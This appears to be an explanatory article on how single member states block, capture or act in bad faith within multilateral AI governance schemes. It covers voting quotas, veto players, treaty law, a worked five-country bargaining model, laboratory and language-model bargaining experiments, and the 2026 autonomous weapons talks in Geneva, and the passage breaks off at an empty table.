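# Member states that block or capture joint decisions in multilateral AI governance

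## What blocking, capture and bad faith mean

Multilateral AI governance is the attempt by several countries to decide together how companies and governments may build and use artificial intelligence. It includes treaty talks, votes at the United Nations and plans, not yet carried out, for advanced AI systems that several governments would own jointly. Each of these requires a rule for making joint decisions, and a single member can sometimes use that rule to stop the others or to turn the scheme to its own advantage.

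Suppose five countries have jointly paid for an AI system and run it from a shared data centre. Their testers find that it discovers security flaws in common software faster than engineers can fix them. The countries must now deploy it to everyone, restrict it to approved users such as power companies, or halt it. Four want to restrict it. The fifth intends to vote no, objecting that its electricity grid runs on old software that will take two years to replace and that some approved user is bound to leak what the system finds.

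*Blocking* is using a vote, a veto or a procedural right to stop a decision that most members want. If the five have agreed to act only together, the fifth country blocks by voting no. It would also block if it held the chair and kept the item off the agenda.

*Capture* means gaining enough control over a joint body's votes, agenda, staff or resources to make it serve one member's ends. A country can capture a joint testing scheme without winning a vote if it supplies most of the testers and their reports turn favourable whenever its companies are ready to sell.

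*Bad faith* is taking part in a scheme while hiding an aim to defeat its purpose or evade its obligations. For example, a government acts in bad faith if it asks for another safety study at every meeting to give its own laboratory time to finish a rival system.

Members have *conflicting interests* when an outcome that benefits one really harms another, whether or not both are honest about it. If the fifth country is telling the truth about its grid, the restricted release protects its partners but exposes its own population to blackouts.

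A vote against a joint decision is weak evidence of a state's motive, because a state can block in good faith, and one acting in bad faith may vote yes every time and then break the agreed rules at home.

### Why an observer often cannot tell

If the fifth country were lying about its grid, its ambassador would give the same speech, cite the same two years and cast the same vote. Secrecy would not reveal the lie either, because honest negotiators are secretive too. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained why in *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), their book on how a group should choose its voting rules. When a deal would leave everyone better off, there is usually a range of possible terms, and each party hides how much it wants the deal in order to get a larger share of the gain. A country that would accept the restricted release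 for a modest sum therefore has good reason to act as if it would never accept.

A member's response to offers reveals somewhat more than its speeches do. The other four countries could offer to pay for new grid software, which would be a *side payment*, meaning money, access or a concession on another matter given in exchange for agreement. Buchanan and Tullock expected rational bargainers in a small group to settle eventually, because somebody has a reason to propose a mutually better deal as long as one exists. A member that turns down every serious offer is therefore probably not just bargaining hard. It may be a *spoiler*, a member that gains more from the scheme's failure than the others could pay it to cooperate. Spoilers can still be honest. The fifth country might refuse the money because it wants its rival system to win, or because it faces blackouts that no sum could make good.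 Conduct outside the negotiations is better evidence of bad faith, for instance a secret training run that the country has promised not to conduct.

### Who can block and who can capture

What a hostile member can do depends first on the *quota*, the number or share of votes needed to pass a decision. Most of the examples below come from Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which covers eighteen bodies and is part of a series on a possible joint project to build artificial general intelligence. The overview is a rough research note that took about 20 hours to produce, and much of its information came from conversations with language models, but it is good enough as a guide to the main rules.

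| Rule | Who can block | Who can capture by votes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: a decision passes only if no member formally objects | Any member | Nobody alone, though a holdout can demand a price | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Unanimity: every member must agree | Any member | Nobody alone, with the same exception | League of Nations, on most matters |
| Simple majority: more than half the votes | Half the members | Whoever gathers just over half | UN General Assembly, on ordinary questions |
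| Supermajority: a required share above one half, such as two thirds | A minority, of just over one third under a two-thirds rule | Whoever gathers the larger share | World Health Organization, for amendments |
| Weighted votes: some members have more votes than others | Any member or group whose weight puts the quota out of reach | The largest contributors | International Monetary Fund (IMF) |
| Permanent veto: named members can each defeat a decision | Each veto holder, or enough ordinary members to deny the quota | Nobody alone | UN Security Council |

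Under consensus, a reluctant government can stay silent and let a decision pass without endorsing it, while strict unanimity requires every government to say yes. Under either rule, one member can block a decision, as in the talks on autonomous weapons that go to a treaty conference in 2026.

Weighted voting can give a member a veto that the rules don't explicitly grant. At the IMF, changes to the charter and to members' financial shares need 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block them alone. At ITER, the international fusion project, the European Union (EU) has about 45.6% of the votes and each of the six other members has 9.1%. The EU would need only one partner to win under a simple majority, which helps explain why the members require unanimity for the budget, the choice of director and many other decisions.

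States have also combined rules to protect particular groups. In the council of the International Seabed Authority, which licenses deep-sea mining, a substantive decision needs the support of two thirds of all members and must not be opposed by a majority in any of four chambers. One chamber consists of the four largest consumers of the minerals concerned, so any three of them can block a decision. In the Security Council, nine of the fifteen members must vote in favour and none of the five permanent members may vote against. According to Forethought, the great powers insisted on the veto and the smaller countries on the high voting threshold.

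None of these arrangements protects a body against capture through its agenda or its staff. A country that cannot win a vote may still choose the testers, draft the options or fund the secretariat.

According to figures reproduced by Forethought, roughly 45% of 266 international organisations from the decades after the Second World War used majority voting, 35% required unanimity and 20% used weighted votes. Security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity. An agreement on powerful AI would directly involve security, so its members may well each demand a veto.

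The quota also affects how much force a decision can have. Lauterpacht (1955), then a judge at the International Court of Justice, discussed this in an opinion on South-West Africa, the territory that South Africa administered under international supervision. The League of Nations had needed the agreement of every member represented at a meeting, but the UN General Assembly decided by simple or two-thirds majority. South Africa objected that this would expose it to stricter supervision than before. Lauterpacht answered that the Assembly's resolutions are generally only recommendations, so South Africa's loss of a veto was roughly offset by the decisions' loss of binding force. The Assembly's votes do have full legal effect on some matters, such as the UN budget and the admission of members. But states are often more willing to be outvoted when they remain free to ignore the result.

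### Veto players and the price of a rule

Under unanimity, the fifth country is what political scientists call a *veto player*, an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Tsebelis (2002) developed the idea in *Veto Players* to compare national governments and the European Union. He began with the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. This set shrinks as veto players become more numerous, as their aims move further apart and as each becomes more united internally. When the set is small, no large change can pass. Whoever makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal picks their favourite outcome from the set, so control of the agenda matters most when several outcomes could pass and not at all when none can.

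Tsebelis noted that "default" would be a more exact word than "status quo". The *default* is what happens if the members decide nothing, and it determines whether a veto keeps a shared AI system off or keeps it running. If the founders agreed to leave the system off until every member consents, a single member can keep it off. If the system is already running and halting it takes a vote, a single veto keeps it running, even if test results are alarming.

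Tsebelis took no side on whether it is good that change is hard, which depends on what one thinks of the default. Some writers on AI want more vetoes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving research institutions a formal power to stop military uses of their work, but acknowledges that hostile actors might capture that power.

A reviewer for the Independent Institute pointed out that Tsebelis's link between veto players and the difficulty of change follows Buchanan and Tullock, whom Tsebelis did not cite. The two economists also asked which rule a sensible member would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of their book, they weighed the cost of being outvoted against the cost of reaching a decision. The first falls as more members must agree and disappears under unanimity.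 The second rises as more members must agree, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule for a given kind of decision minimizes the sum of the two costs, and it usually requires less than unanimity.

Agreement becomes much harder near unanimity because members can hold out. When partners are replaceable, a member that asks too much loses its place in the deal to another. Under unanimity the others need every member's consent, so each member can try to take the entire gain from agreement for itself. Buchanan and Tullock wrote that rewards would go to "stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". They added that a small step away from unanimity removes much of the problem, as in towns where changing the permitted use of a plot needs the consent of four fifths of the neighbouring owners. Under the same rule, a scheme of five countries would need only four votes, so no single country could block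 a decision to demand more for itself.

They allowed for different decisions to have different rules. Where a collective decision could severely harm a member, that member may reasonably refuse to join unless it has something close to a veto. Existing organisations follow a similar pattern, with the strictest rules in Forethought's survey usually applying to money, security and changes to the founding treaty. A shared AI project could likewise require near-unanimity to release a dangerous system but only a bare majority to pause it for a week.

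The theory fits governments imperfectly. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that members do not know in advance who will be in the majority, but a country that owns most of the computer chips knows it will matter more than the rest. They also mostly assumed that members must stay in the group, whereas states usually have an *outside option*, which is what a state gets if it leaves or if talks fail. A state with a good outside option can threaten to leave. The majority can also use an outside option by *forum shifting*, which means moving the negotiation to another body because the first is blocked or unfavourable.

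### What treaty law requires

If the five countries have signed a treaty, general rules of international law apply to it too, mainly those set out in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969. Article 26 requires the parties to perform a treaty "in good faith", and Article 31 requires them to interpret it in good faith. Article 18 requires a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

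Article 60 sets out what the others may do after a *material breach*. A state commits one by repudiating the treaty without a ground that the Convention recognises, or by violating a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty among many states, three responses are then open:

- The other parties may, by unanimous agreement, suspend or end the treaty, either towards the offender alone or for everybody.
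- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any innocent party may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. A cap on the training of AI systems would probably qualify, because each country holds back only on the expectation that the others do.

The collective response requires every innocent party to agree, so one friend of the offender can prevent it. The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, a state must notify the others and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If one objects, the parties must seek a settlement. A state that knows of the breach and acquiesces in the treaty's continued operation can lose the right to invoke the breach. But Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach, so the founders of an AI scheme can write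 faster and more precise remedies into theirs.

Neither article forbids a state from voting no. Article 26 obliges the parties to carry out what they promised, but a treaty that requires everyone's consent for decisions gives each party the right to withhold it. Using that right is not a repudiation of the treaty, and it violates no essential provision unless the parties have also promised to vote in a certain way or only on certain grounds. Even when fraud is proven, Article 49 only allows a state that was induced to join by another's fraud to treat its own consent as invalid. The deceived state can then leave the treaty, but the state that deceived it keeps its vote.

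Treaty law does not require negotiators to give every state a veto. Under Article 9 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an international conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. But outvoted states do not have to join the treaty, and under Article 40 an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to accept it. A majority can therefore adopt a treaty over a country's objection without binding that country, which may be the one it most wanted to constrain.

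States can, however, agree in advance on what counts as a proper reason for voting no. The UN Charter lists conditions for admitting new members, and in 1948 the International Court of Justice advised on whether governments could add others. According to Liang, a lawyer in the UN Secretariat, the judges held by nine votes to six that a member may not make its consent depend on conditions outside the list. But they also held that the reasons behind an actual vote were a matter of individual judgment, "clearly subject to no control", and confined their answer to what a government states about its vote. A government that openly gives a forbidden reason is therefore in breach, but it is much harder to challenge one that gives no reason or cites a permitted reason it does not believe.

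## One saboteur or two rivals: a worked model with five countries

The fifth country votes no on the restricted release, and the other four have to guess why. It may be a *saboteur*, a member that acts in bad faith and votes whichever way hurts the scheme most, or it may be an honest rival that would really suffer blackouts. Working through the sums for each case shows that the right responses are nearly opposite.

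### How many saboteurs a quota can withstand

Suppose a scheme has *n* members with one vote each, a decision needs *q* votes, and *f* of the members are saboteurs. Nobody knows which ones, so the founders want a quota *q* that works whichever members are the saboteurs.

Saboteurs who want to block will all vote no. The other *n* − *f* members can still act, provided they agree among themselves, if their votes alone meet the quota:

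*q* ≤ *n* − *f*

Saboteurs who want to capture a decision will all vote yes to something harmful and look for cooperating members to make up the numbers. Of the *q* votes they need, *f* are their own and *q* − *f* must come from members who cooperate. If cooperating members are to form a majority of every winning coalition, *q* − *f* has to be greater than *f*, which in whole votes means:

*q* ≥ 2*f* + 1

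A quota can meet both conditions only if 2*f* + 1 is at most *n* − *f*. A scheme designed for *f* saboteurs therefore needs at least 3*f* + 1 members.

With five countries and one saboteur, the quota must be at least 3 and at most 4, so either number works. With two saboteurs, no quota works, because it would have to be at least 5 and at most 3.

| Quota, out of 5 | Votes needed to block | Cooperating votes one saboteur needs to pass a decision | Cooperating votes two saboteurs need |
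|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

A quota of 4 makes capture harder than a quota of 3, but it lets the saboteur block a decision if one of the four cooperating countries withholds its vote out of honest doubt.

Founders could ask for less than a cooperating majority. If they only want every winning coalition to include at least one cooperating member, the lower limit on the quota drops to *f* + 1, and five countries with a quota of 3 can withstand two saboteurs. But the two would then need to bribe, frighten or mislead just one honest government to reach the quota. Meeting the stricter condition with two saboteurs takes seven members and a quota of 5. A body of 193 members, the size of the UN General Assembly, could withstand at most 64 saboteurs, and only with a quota of 129, just over two thirds.

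Computer scientists have known the same bound for decades. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, asked how the working parts of a computer system can agree when faulty parts send them contradictory messages. They imagined generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, who communicate only by messenger. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

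Three generals cannot manage this if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the other lieutenant reasons the same way and retreats. Lamport and colleagues showed that coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, and they gave a procedure that works with that number. With four generals, each lieutenant passes on the order he received and then follows the majority of what he has heard.

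The comparison with governments holds for the numerical limit but for little else. Traitors do damage by telling different people different things, and Lamport and colleagues found that the limit disappears once generals can send signed messages that nobody can forge. Open roll-call votes already give countries something similar, but the limits on the quota remain because they come from counting votes and hold even when everyone knows how everyone voted.

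Loyal generals follow the agreed procedure and also want the same thing. Lamport and colleagues said that if they split almost evenly between attack and retreat, neither choice could be called bad. But four honest governments could split two against two over the restricted release, and the losers might face blackouts.

Finally, a quota of 4 lets four countries pass a decision, but it doesn't ensure that the fifth will carry it out. A computer system can ignore a faulty part, but an outvoted country still runs its own data centres. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) cites an argument by the economists Maggi and Morelli that without outside enforcement, a voting rule works only if members find it worth obeying, which may leave unanimity as the only rule they respect.

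### What happens if nobody decides

In Lamport's Byzantine generals problem, the generals retreat if the commander sends no order. The founders of an AI scheme also have to choose a default for when members reach no decision, and their choice determines who benefits from a deadlock.

Under unanimity, one country can block any change to the default. Under a lower quota, blocking takes *n* − *q* + 1 countries, so any two of the five can block when the quota is 4. A rule of "no deployment without approval" therefore suits a government that wants the scheme to fail, while "deployment unless stopped" suits one whose companies already sell access to the system. Founders can also make the default change over time. If each approval lapses after six months unless *q* countries renew it, a blocker can end a deployment but cannot prolong one.

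The default also affects the terms of a deal. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026) restates a 1978 model by Romer and Rosenthal in which one side proposes a policy and the other can only accept it or veto it and keep the status quo. Suppose the release of the system is measured on a scale from 0 (off) to 10 (open to everyone), and country A wants 10 while country B wants 3. If the default is 0, in this model B will accept anything up to 6, because 6 is as far from its ideal as 0 is, so A proposes 6. If a limited release at level 5 is already running, B will veto anything higher, and the system stays at 5. B gets closer to what it wants with a default of 5 than with a default of 0, even though it likes caution, because A can demand more when B dislikes the default more.

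When no single country's vote is indispensable, a good fallback can hurt the country that has it. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes three-person games under majority rule in which the players receive fixed default shares if they never agree. With one round of bargaining, the player with a default share of 5% settles for the least, accepting almost any offer. With two rounds, theory predicts that the player with a default share of 90% will settle for the least, probably because the last proposer would seek the other player's vote instead. The player with the 90% default therefore has to settle early or risk getting nothing.

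Antarctic Treaty meetings offer some evidence on defaults, because they work by consensus and existing arrangements usually remain in force when a proposal fails. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 government working papers submitted since 1991. Of the proposals to revise something that already existed, 80% were adopted in the year they were submitted, compared with only 38% of proposals for something new. In 2025, the parties agreed on a revised management plan for one colony of emperor penguins but still disagreed about special protection for the species. Revisions are probably less controversial to begin with, so the default can't explain the whole gap. But the pattern fits their model of consensus, in which each member has a limit on how demanding a proposal it will let through, and the lowest limit binds everyone, however many members are opposed.

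### Paying a rival who would really lose

Now suppose B is honest. Releasing the system would be worth $6 billion to A and cost B $4 billion, and the other three countries don't mind either way. B has a veto, and the default is no release.

The release creates a combined gain of 2, so A can afford to pay for B's consent. Any payment between 4 and 6 leaves both better off. The standard rule for choosing among such deals, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. If A pays *p*, A gains 6 − *p* and B gains *p* − 4. The product is largest when *p* is 5, which leaves each country 1 better off.

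This example also answers Guttman's (1998) objection that unanimity lets a small minority stop a project with large benefits for everyone else. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, replied that if the benefits exceed the costs, there must be some version of the project that everyone could accept with compensation. A majority vote would also have released the system, but B would have been 4 billion poorer.

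If A gains 4 billion and B loses 6 billion, no payment works, because B needs more than 6 billion to agree and A will not pay more than 4 billion. Outvoting B would cause a net loss of 2 billion, so B's veto is useful here, even if it annoys the others. They can still try to reduce B's loss, for example by delaying the release until B has replaced its grid software.

A different default would change who has to pay. Suppose deployment goes ahead unless both countries agree to stop it. When A gains 4 and B loses 6, B now pays A 5 to hold back. When A gains 6 and B loses 4, B can't offer enough, so the release goes ahead and B bears the whole loss. As long as bargaining works smoothly, the system is released in the same cases as before. But in both examples the new default makes A 5 billion richer and B 5 billion poorer, so the founders are likely to fight over it when they write the rules.

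Bargaining works smoothly only if members can transfer enough money or other benefits to one another. In *Policy Experimentation in Committees*, Anesi and Bowen modelled a committee that repeatedly chooses between a risky reform and a safe alternative. Even a small amount of redistribution makes the best outcome possible if no member holds a veto, but the committee needs a larger amount if some members do. Founders who grant vetoes should therefore also set up a compensation fund, or they will lose releases that would have left everyone better off.

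### When the loss is a pretence

Suppose B's grid is fine and the release would cost it nothing. B claims a loss of 4 anyway, A pays 5 as before, and B gets 5 of the 6 billion. If both had known the truth, Nash's method would have given them 3 each, so the lie earns B an extra 2.

A can try to protect itself by offering only 3, which we assume a pretender would accept and an honest B would refuse. Offering 5 leaves A with 1 for certain, while offering 3 leaves it with 3 if B is lying and nothing if B is honest. The lower offer is better for A on average if it thinks the chance that B is honest is below two thirds. So A may offer 3 even when it believes B is probably telling the truth. If B is honest, it then blocks a release that both could have gained from, so the possibility of lying can hurt an honest B as well as A.

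An inspection of the grid would solve this, and the model gives a rough estimate of its value. If A thinks B is equally likely to be honest or pretending, it offers 3 billion, and the two countries together gain 3 billion on average. If inspectors establish the truth first, the countries make the right deal each time and gain 4 billion on average. An inspection is therefore worth buying if it costs less than 1 billion. An honest B should welcome it, since otherwise B gets no deal.

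A cheaper test is for A to offer compensation in a form that only a real victim would want. New grid software is valuable to a country with an old grid and nearly worthless to one that has already replaced it. If B turns down the software and asks for cash instead, A has some evidence that B is not a real victim.

Verification can't help if B gains 8 from the scheme's failure, perhaps because its own laboratory would then dominate the market. A can pay at most 6, which is too little to win B's consent, so B is a spoiler. But if the other three countries each gained 1 from the release, the four together could pay up to 9, enough to buy B's consent.

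If all gains and losses count, outvoting this spoiler destroys 2 billion of value, just as outvoting the honest rival did when A gained 4 and B lost 6. The cases differ in whether the others should count B's gain at all. Most people would count avoided blackouts, but few would count the profits of a secret project that B had promised not to run. No bargaining formula settles that question, and governments will disagree about the cases in between.

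### Matching the response to the member

The remedy for a saboteur is a voting quota that it cannot block and, if that is not enough, exclusion. Paying it is a mistake, because it will take the 5 billion and keep looking for ways to wreck the scheme, and the other members will notice that objecting is profitable.

When two of the five countries are saboteurs, no quota is safe, but expelling one saboteur leaves four members, only one of them a saboteur, and a quota of 3 then works. If the group expels an honest country by mistake, two of the four remaining members are saboteurs, which is worse than before. The vote on exclusion can also be abused, since the two saboteurs can block it if the quota is 4 and need only one credulous partner to expel a cooperating country if it is 3. A sensible treaty would therefore allow exclusion only on evidence of a broken promise, such as a secret training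 run, and not for voting against a proposal.

The threat also has to be believable. Van Elteren and Kleshnina studied a model in which two members take turns making proposals, and a veto is supposed to end all meaningful cooperation. But after a veto, the next proposer does better by offering something modest that the vetoing member will accept. The punishment then collapses, and the other side can foresee this. Restricting what members may propose after a veto, or penalizing them for departing from the punishment, can restore the threat. In simulations of a related game, pairs of learning agents agreed most of the time, even where one could have gained by abandoning its learned rule. A long record of agreement is therefore poor evidence that a scheme would survive a determined saboteur.

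If B is an honest rival, the other four countries can compensate it when their gains are large enough to cover its loss, and otherwise offer it protection. This could be a veto limited to releases that threaten a member's power supply, or a guaranteed delay. If the four treat an honest B as a saboteur and outvote it, they may inflict a loss of 6 to gain 4, and they also give B a reason to leave.

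The founders will rarely know which kind of member they face, so they have to verify this before applying either remedy. When they can't, the best compromise for five countries is probably a quota of 3 or 4 combined with automatic compensation for losses that a member can document. A lone saboteur then can't block decisions, and a member with real losses is at least compensated for them.

### What happens when people play the game

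Experimenters have tested parts of this reasoning by paying students to bargain. Most have used a game devised by Baron and Ferejohn (1989). A computer picks one member of a group at random to propose how to divide a sum of money, and everybody votes. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the computer picks again. In theory the first proposal always passes, because the proposer can work out the least that each voter would accept.

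Miller and Vanberg ran the game at Oxford with 48 students in groups of three, half under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each group started with £20 and lost 10% of the remaining money after every failed round. The students played 15 times with changing partners. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. The gap was barely statistically significant, and the test treated each student's votes as independent of one another.

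Part of the gap arises because three people are harder to satisfy than two. But the students also became tougher, as Buchanan and Tullock had predicted. In theory, waiting for the next round was worth about 30% of the pot. Students turned down 64% of offers at that level under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. For more generous offers, the rule made no difference. Students gained little by holding out. In 22 cases where the group went on to a second round, students who had refused offers averaging 28% then received offers averaging 32%. If that was a share of the smaller pot, they had gained about 16 pence.

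Groups decided faster under majority rule, but the proposals were less equal. In the last ten periods under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one student nothing, and proposers asked for around 60% for themselves. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each student at least 30%. A failed round cost the group only £2, so a student who disliked risk might well have preferred unanimity.

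The experiment is less informative about harmful decisions, because no proposal could leave anyone with less than zero. It measured how hard it was to reach agreement, but left out the losses that B could use its veto to prevent.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, again found more delay under unanimity than under majority rule, in both small and large groups. They also found that proposals failed more often in large groups under either rule. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* (2020), a survey of the field, reports the study's group-size result differently, saying that groups of seven were slower than groups of three under majority rule but no slower under unanimity.

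Giving one member a veto has different effects from giving everyone a veto. Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, compared three-person committees in which one member could block any decision with committees in which nobody could. After a failed vote, the money being divided shrank by 50% in some committees and by 5% in others (Sung 2007, *Dissertation abstract*). Committees with a veto player took longer to decide, especially when the money shrank by only 5%. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that most of the extra delay arose when members without a veto made proposals that did not pass at once. Veto players kept larger shares than other proposers did and were much less willing to compromise.

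Veto holders still took less than theory allows. Winter (1994) showed in *Voting And Vetoing* that members without a veto would earn nothing in equilibrium, and considered deadlines and extra members as ways to limit the veto holder's power. Urgency alone doesn't seem to limit it, since ordinary members in the experiment accepted lower shares when delay was expensive. A later theoretical paper, *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, gives more reason for hope about committees that divide a budget repeatedly and start each time from the last division. Ordinary members who are patient and already hold large shares will protect each other, because each expects to be the next target.

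Miller and Vanberg's students could not talk to each other, and talking changes the results. *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reviews experiments by Agranov and Tergiman in which members could communicate. Under majority rule, members sent private messages naming the lowest share they would accept, and proposers exploited the competition among them. Under unanimity, members talked publicly about fairness and agreed much faster than silent groups had. This suggests silence caused some of the delay Miller and Vanberg measured.

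Diplomats, however, usually lose something by talking longer. In Merkel and Vanberg's *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end without a deal. Under that condition, unanimity led to longer discussions. According to the survey, talks under unanimity also broke down more often, particularly when the players would receive unequal amounts if talks failed. Countries with very different alternatives to a deal are in much the same position.

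In an experiment reported in *Veto power and coalition formation in the commons*, five players shared a resource that they could overuse. Coalitions of all five formed more often when one player could impose membership than when the others could refuse and make a counter-proposal. States can always refuse to join, so the second version is the realistic one. In a second experiment, *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016) found that majority voting with a separate right of veto worked better than plain unanimity for groups that needed to pool what each member knew. Under such a rule, a country in an AI scheme could report a worrying test result with an ordinary no vote and save its veto for a real threat to its interests.

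Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, ran similar games in which copies of one language model represented three groups, each told to get the best payoff for its own side. Unlike in the Oxford game, some deals left a group worse off than having no deal. GPT-4.1 played 12 games with conflicting interests twice under each voting rule. Majority voting passed 15 of 24 offers, all of which harmed at least one group. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited all three groups.

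A second model, Qwen3-Next-80B, then played 60 games under unanimity. In one, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if talks failed. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first, who could make the only offer, proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second voted it down. Judged by the vote alone, the second representative looks like a blocker, even though it had suggested a deal that was good for everyone. In all 60 games, the party at risk had asked for a plan from which all three would gain, and it voted against every offer that would have left it with fewer points than failed talks.

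The rejected plan was also worth more in total than the requested one, 181 points against 169. The game didn't allow transfers, but if the first representative could have given away 20 of its 77 points, all three would have beaten their fallbacks and the first would still have done better than under the requested plan. Ali found a simple partial remedy: showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan. With that count, 31 of 60 games ended in a deal that benefited everyone, up from 6. Picking one of the four plans at random would have put such a deal to a vote about half the time, so the count mainly corrected poor proposals.

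Ali's players are copies of a single model that all see the true payoffs, which makes them a weak guide to how governments behave. The Oxford students also knew the size of the pot. None of these experiments let a player invent a loss to get more in return for its agreement, so they don't test the pretence problem. Ali's method of comparing requests with votes would still be useful to real negotiators, because a record of what each member asked for before the vote can at least distinguish a country that offered a workable alternative from one that only said no.

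## Autonomous weapons talks, where any state can block

Since 2013, governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons under a procedure that lets any one of 128 countries block a decision. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Once activated, it relies on sensors and a stored description of what to hit, so the operator may not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. Many military drones are not autonomous weapons because a human operator still chooses each target remotely.

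The talks are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Members can add a protocol for each kind of weapon, such as mines or blinding lasers, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Members decide by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to the minimum that every member will accept, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. The most recent protocol dates from 2003.

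If the members decide nothing, the general law of war still applies, so armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. But no state has to accept a specific limit on weapons' autonomy, which suits governments that are already building autonomous weapons.

### From the first meetings to the vote of October 2026

The CCW's members first held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member. The next chance to start treaty negotiations came at the five-yearly review conference in December 2021. Michael Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the conference ended without a conclusive agreement. The states agreed only to keep talking. Amnesty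 International UK blamed Russia and the United States, both of which were investing heavily in the technology.

In 2023 the members instructed the experts to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). *Instrument* is a deliberately vague diplomatic term that covers anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines. The experts adopted their final report in September 2026, at a session that ran into the early hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report significantly watered down, but said a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules.

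Supporters of a treaty then made two proposals for the review conference in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Neither plan met the goal of UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

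On 29 October 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all UN members can vote on disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to support negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those abstaining, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

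Fewer countries wanted a binding treaty than voted for the resolution. It called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" (Magnus Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and a government could vote for that and still prefer voluntary guidelines. During the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that wanted binding rules, A News reported. If nearly all of them belong to the CCW, they would still have had the 86 votes out of 128 that a two-thirds rule would require.

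### The conference of November 2026

On Sunday 15 November, the eve of the opening, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected the dispute that later stopped the conference. They expected Russia to object to the long-standing practice of letting observers speak, and thought this could delay the real discussion by a day or more.

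On Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. This prevented the conference from adopting an agenda, and proceedings stopped before noon. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador presiding, opened informal consultations but had found no solution six hours later. Russia's representative nevertheless promised the conference his country's "full, positive and constructive support".

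On Tuesday 17 and Wednesday 18 November, the talks continued behind closed doors, and for much of the week states met in public only a handful of times. The closed format let delegates discuss a mandate for the experts without first settling the dispute about observers. But it also kept observers out of many discussions, so Russia got much of what it wanted even though it had not won the argument. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had supported Schialer's plan, and a dozen states had asked for a one-year deadline instead.

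On Thursday 19 November, Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some of them to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. This detail comes from Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, a machine-edited news summary, so it deserves less weight than the agency reports. By the evening, the main parts of the proposed mandate were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed on.

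On Friday 20 November, negotiators considered a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Løvold wrote that nobody seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. The talks ran past their deadline, and delegates had to move to a smaller room upstairs because technicians needed the main hall for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship. Shortly before midnight, during what was supposed to be a short break, delegates crowded around the Russian representative, and later about 15 of them negotiated on a staircase.

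On Saturday 21 November, supporters of a treaty kept giving up parts of the text to win over Russia and the United States, and a deal emerged after 4:00. Løvold (2026) recorded the successive versions in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

| Time | Wording under discussion | Effect |
|---|---|---|
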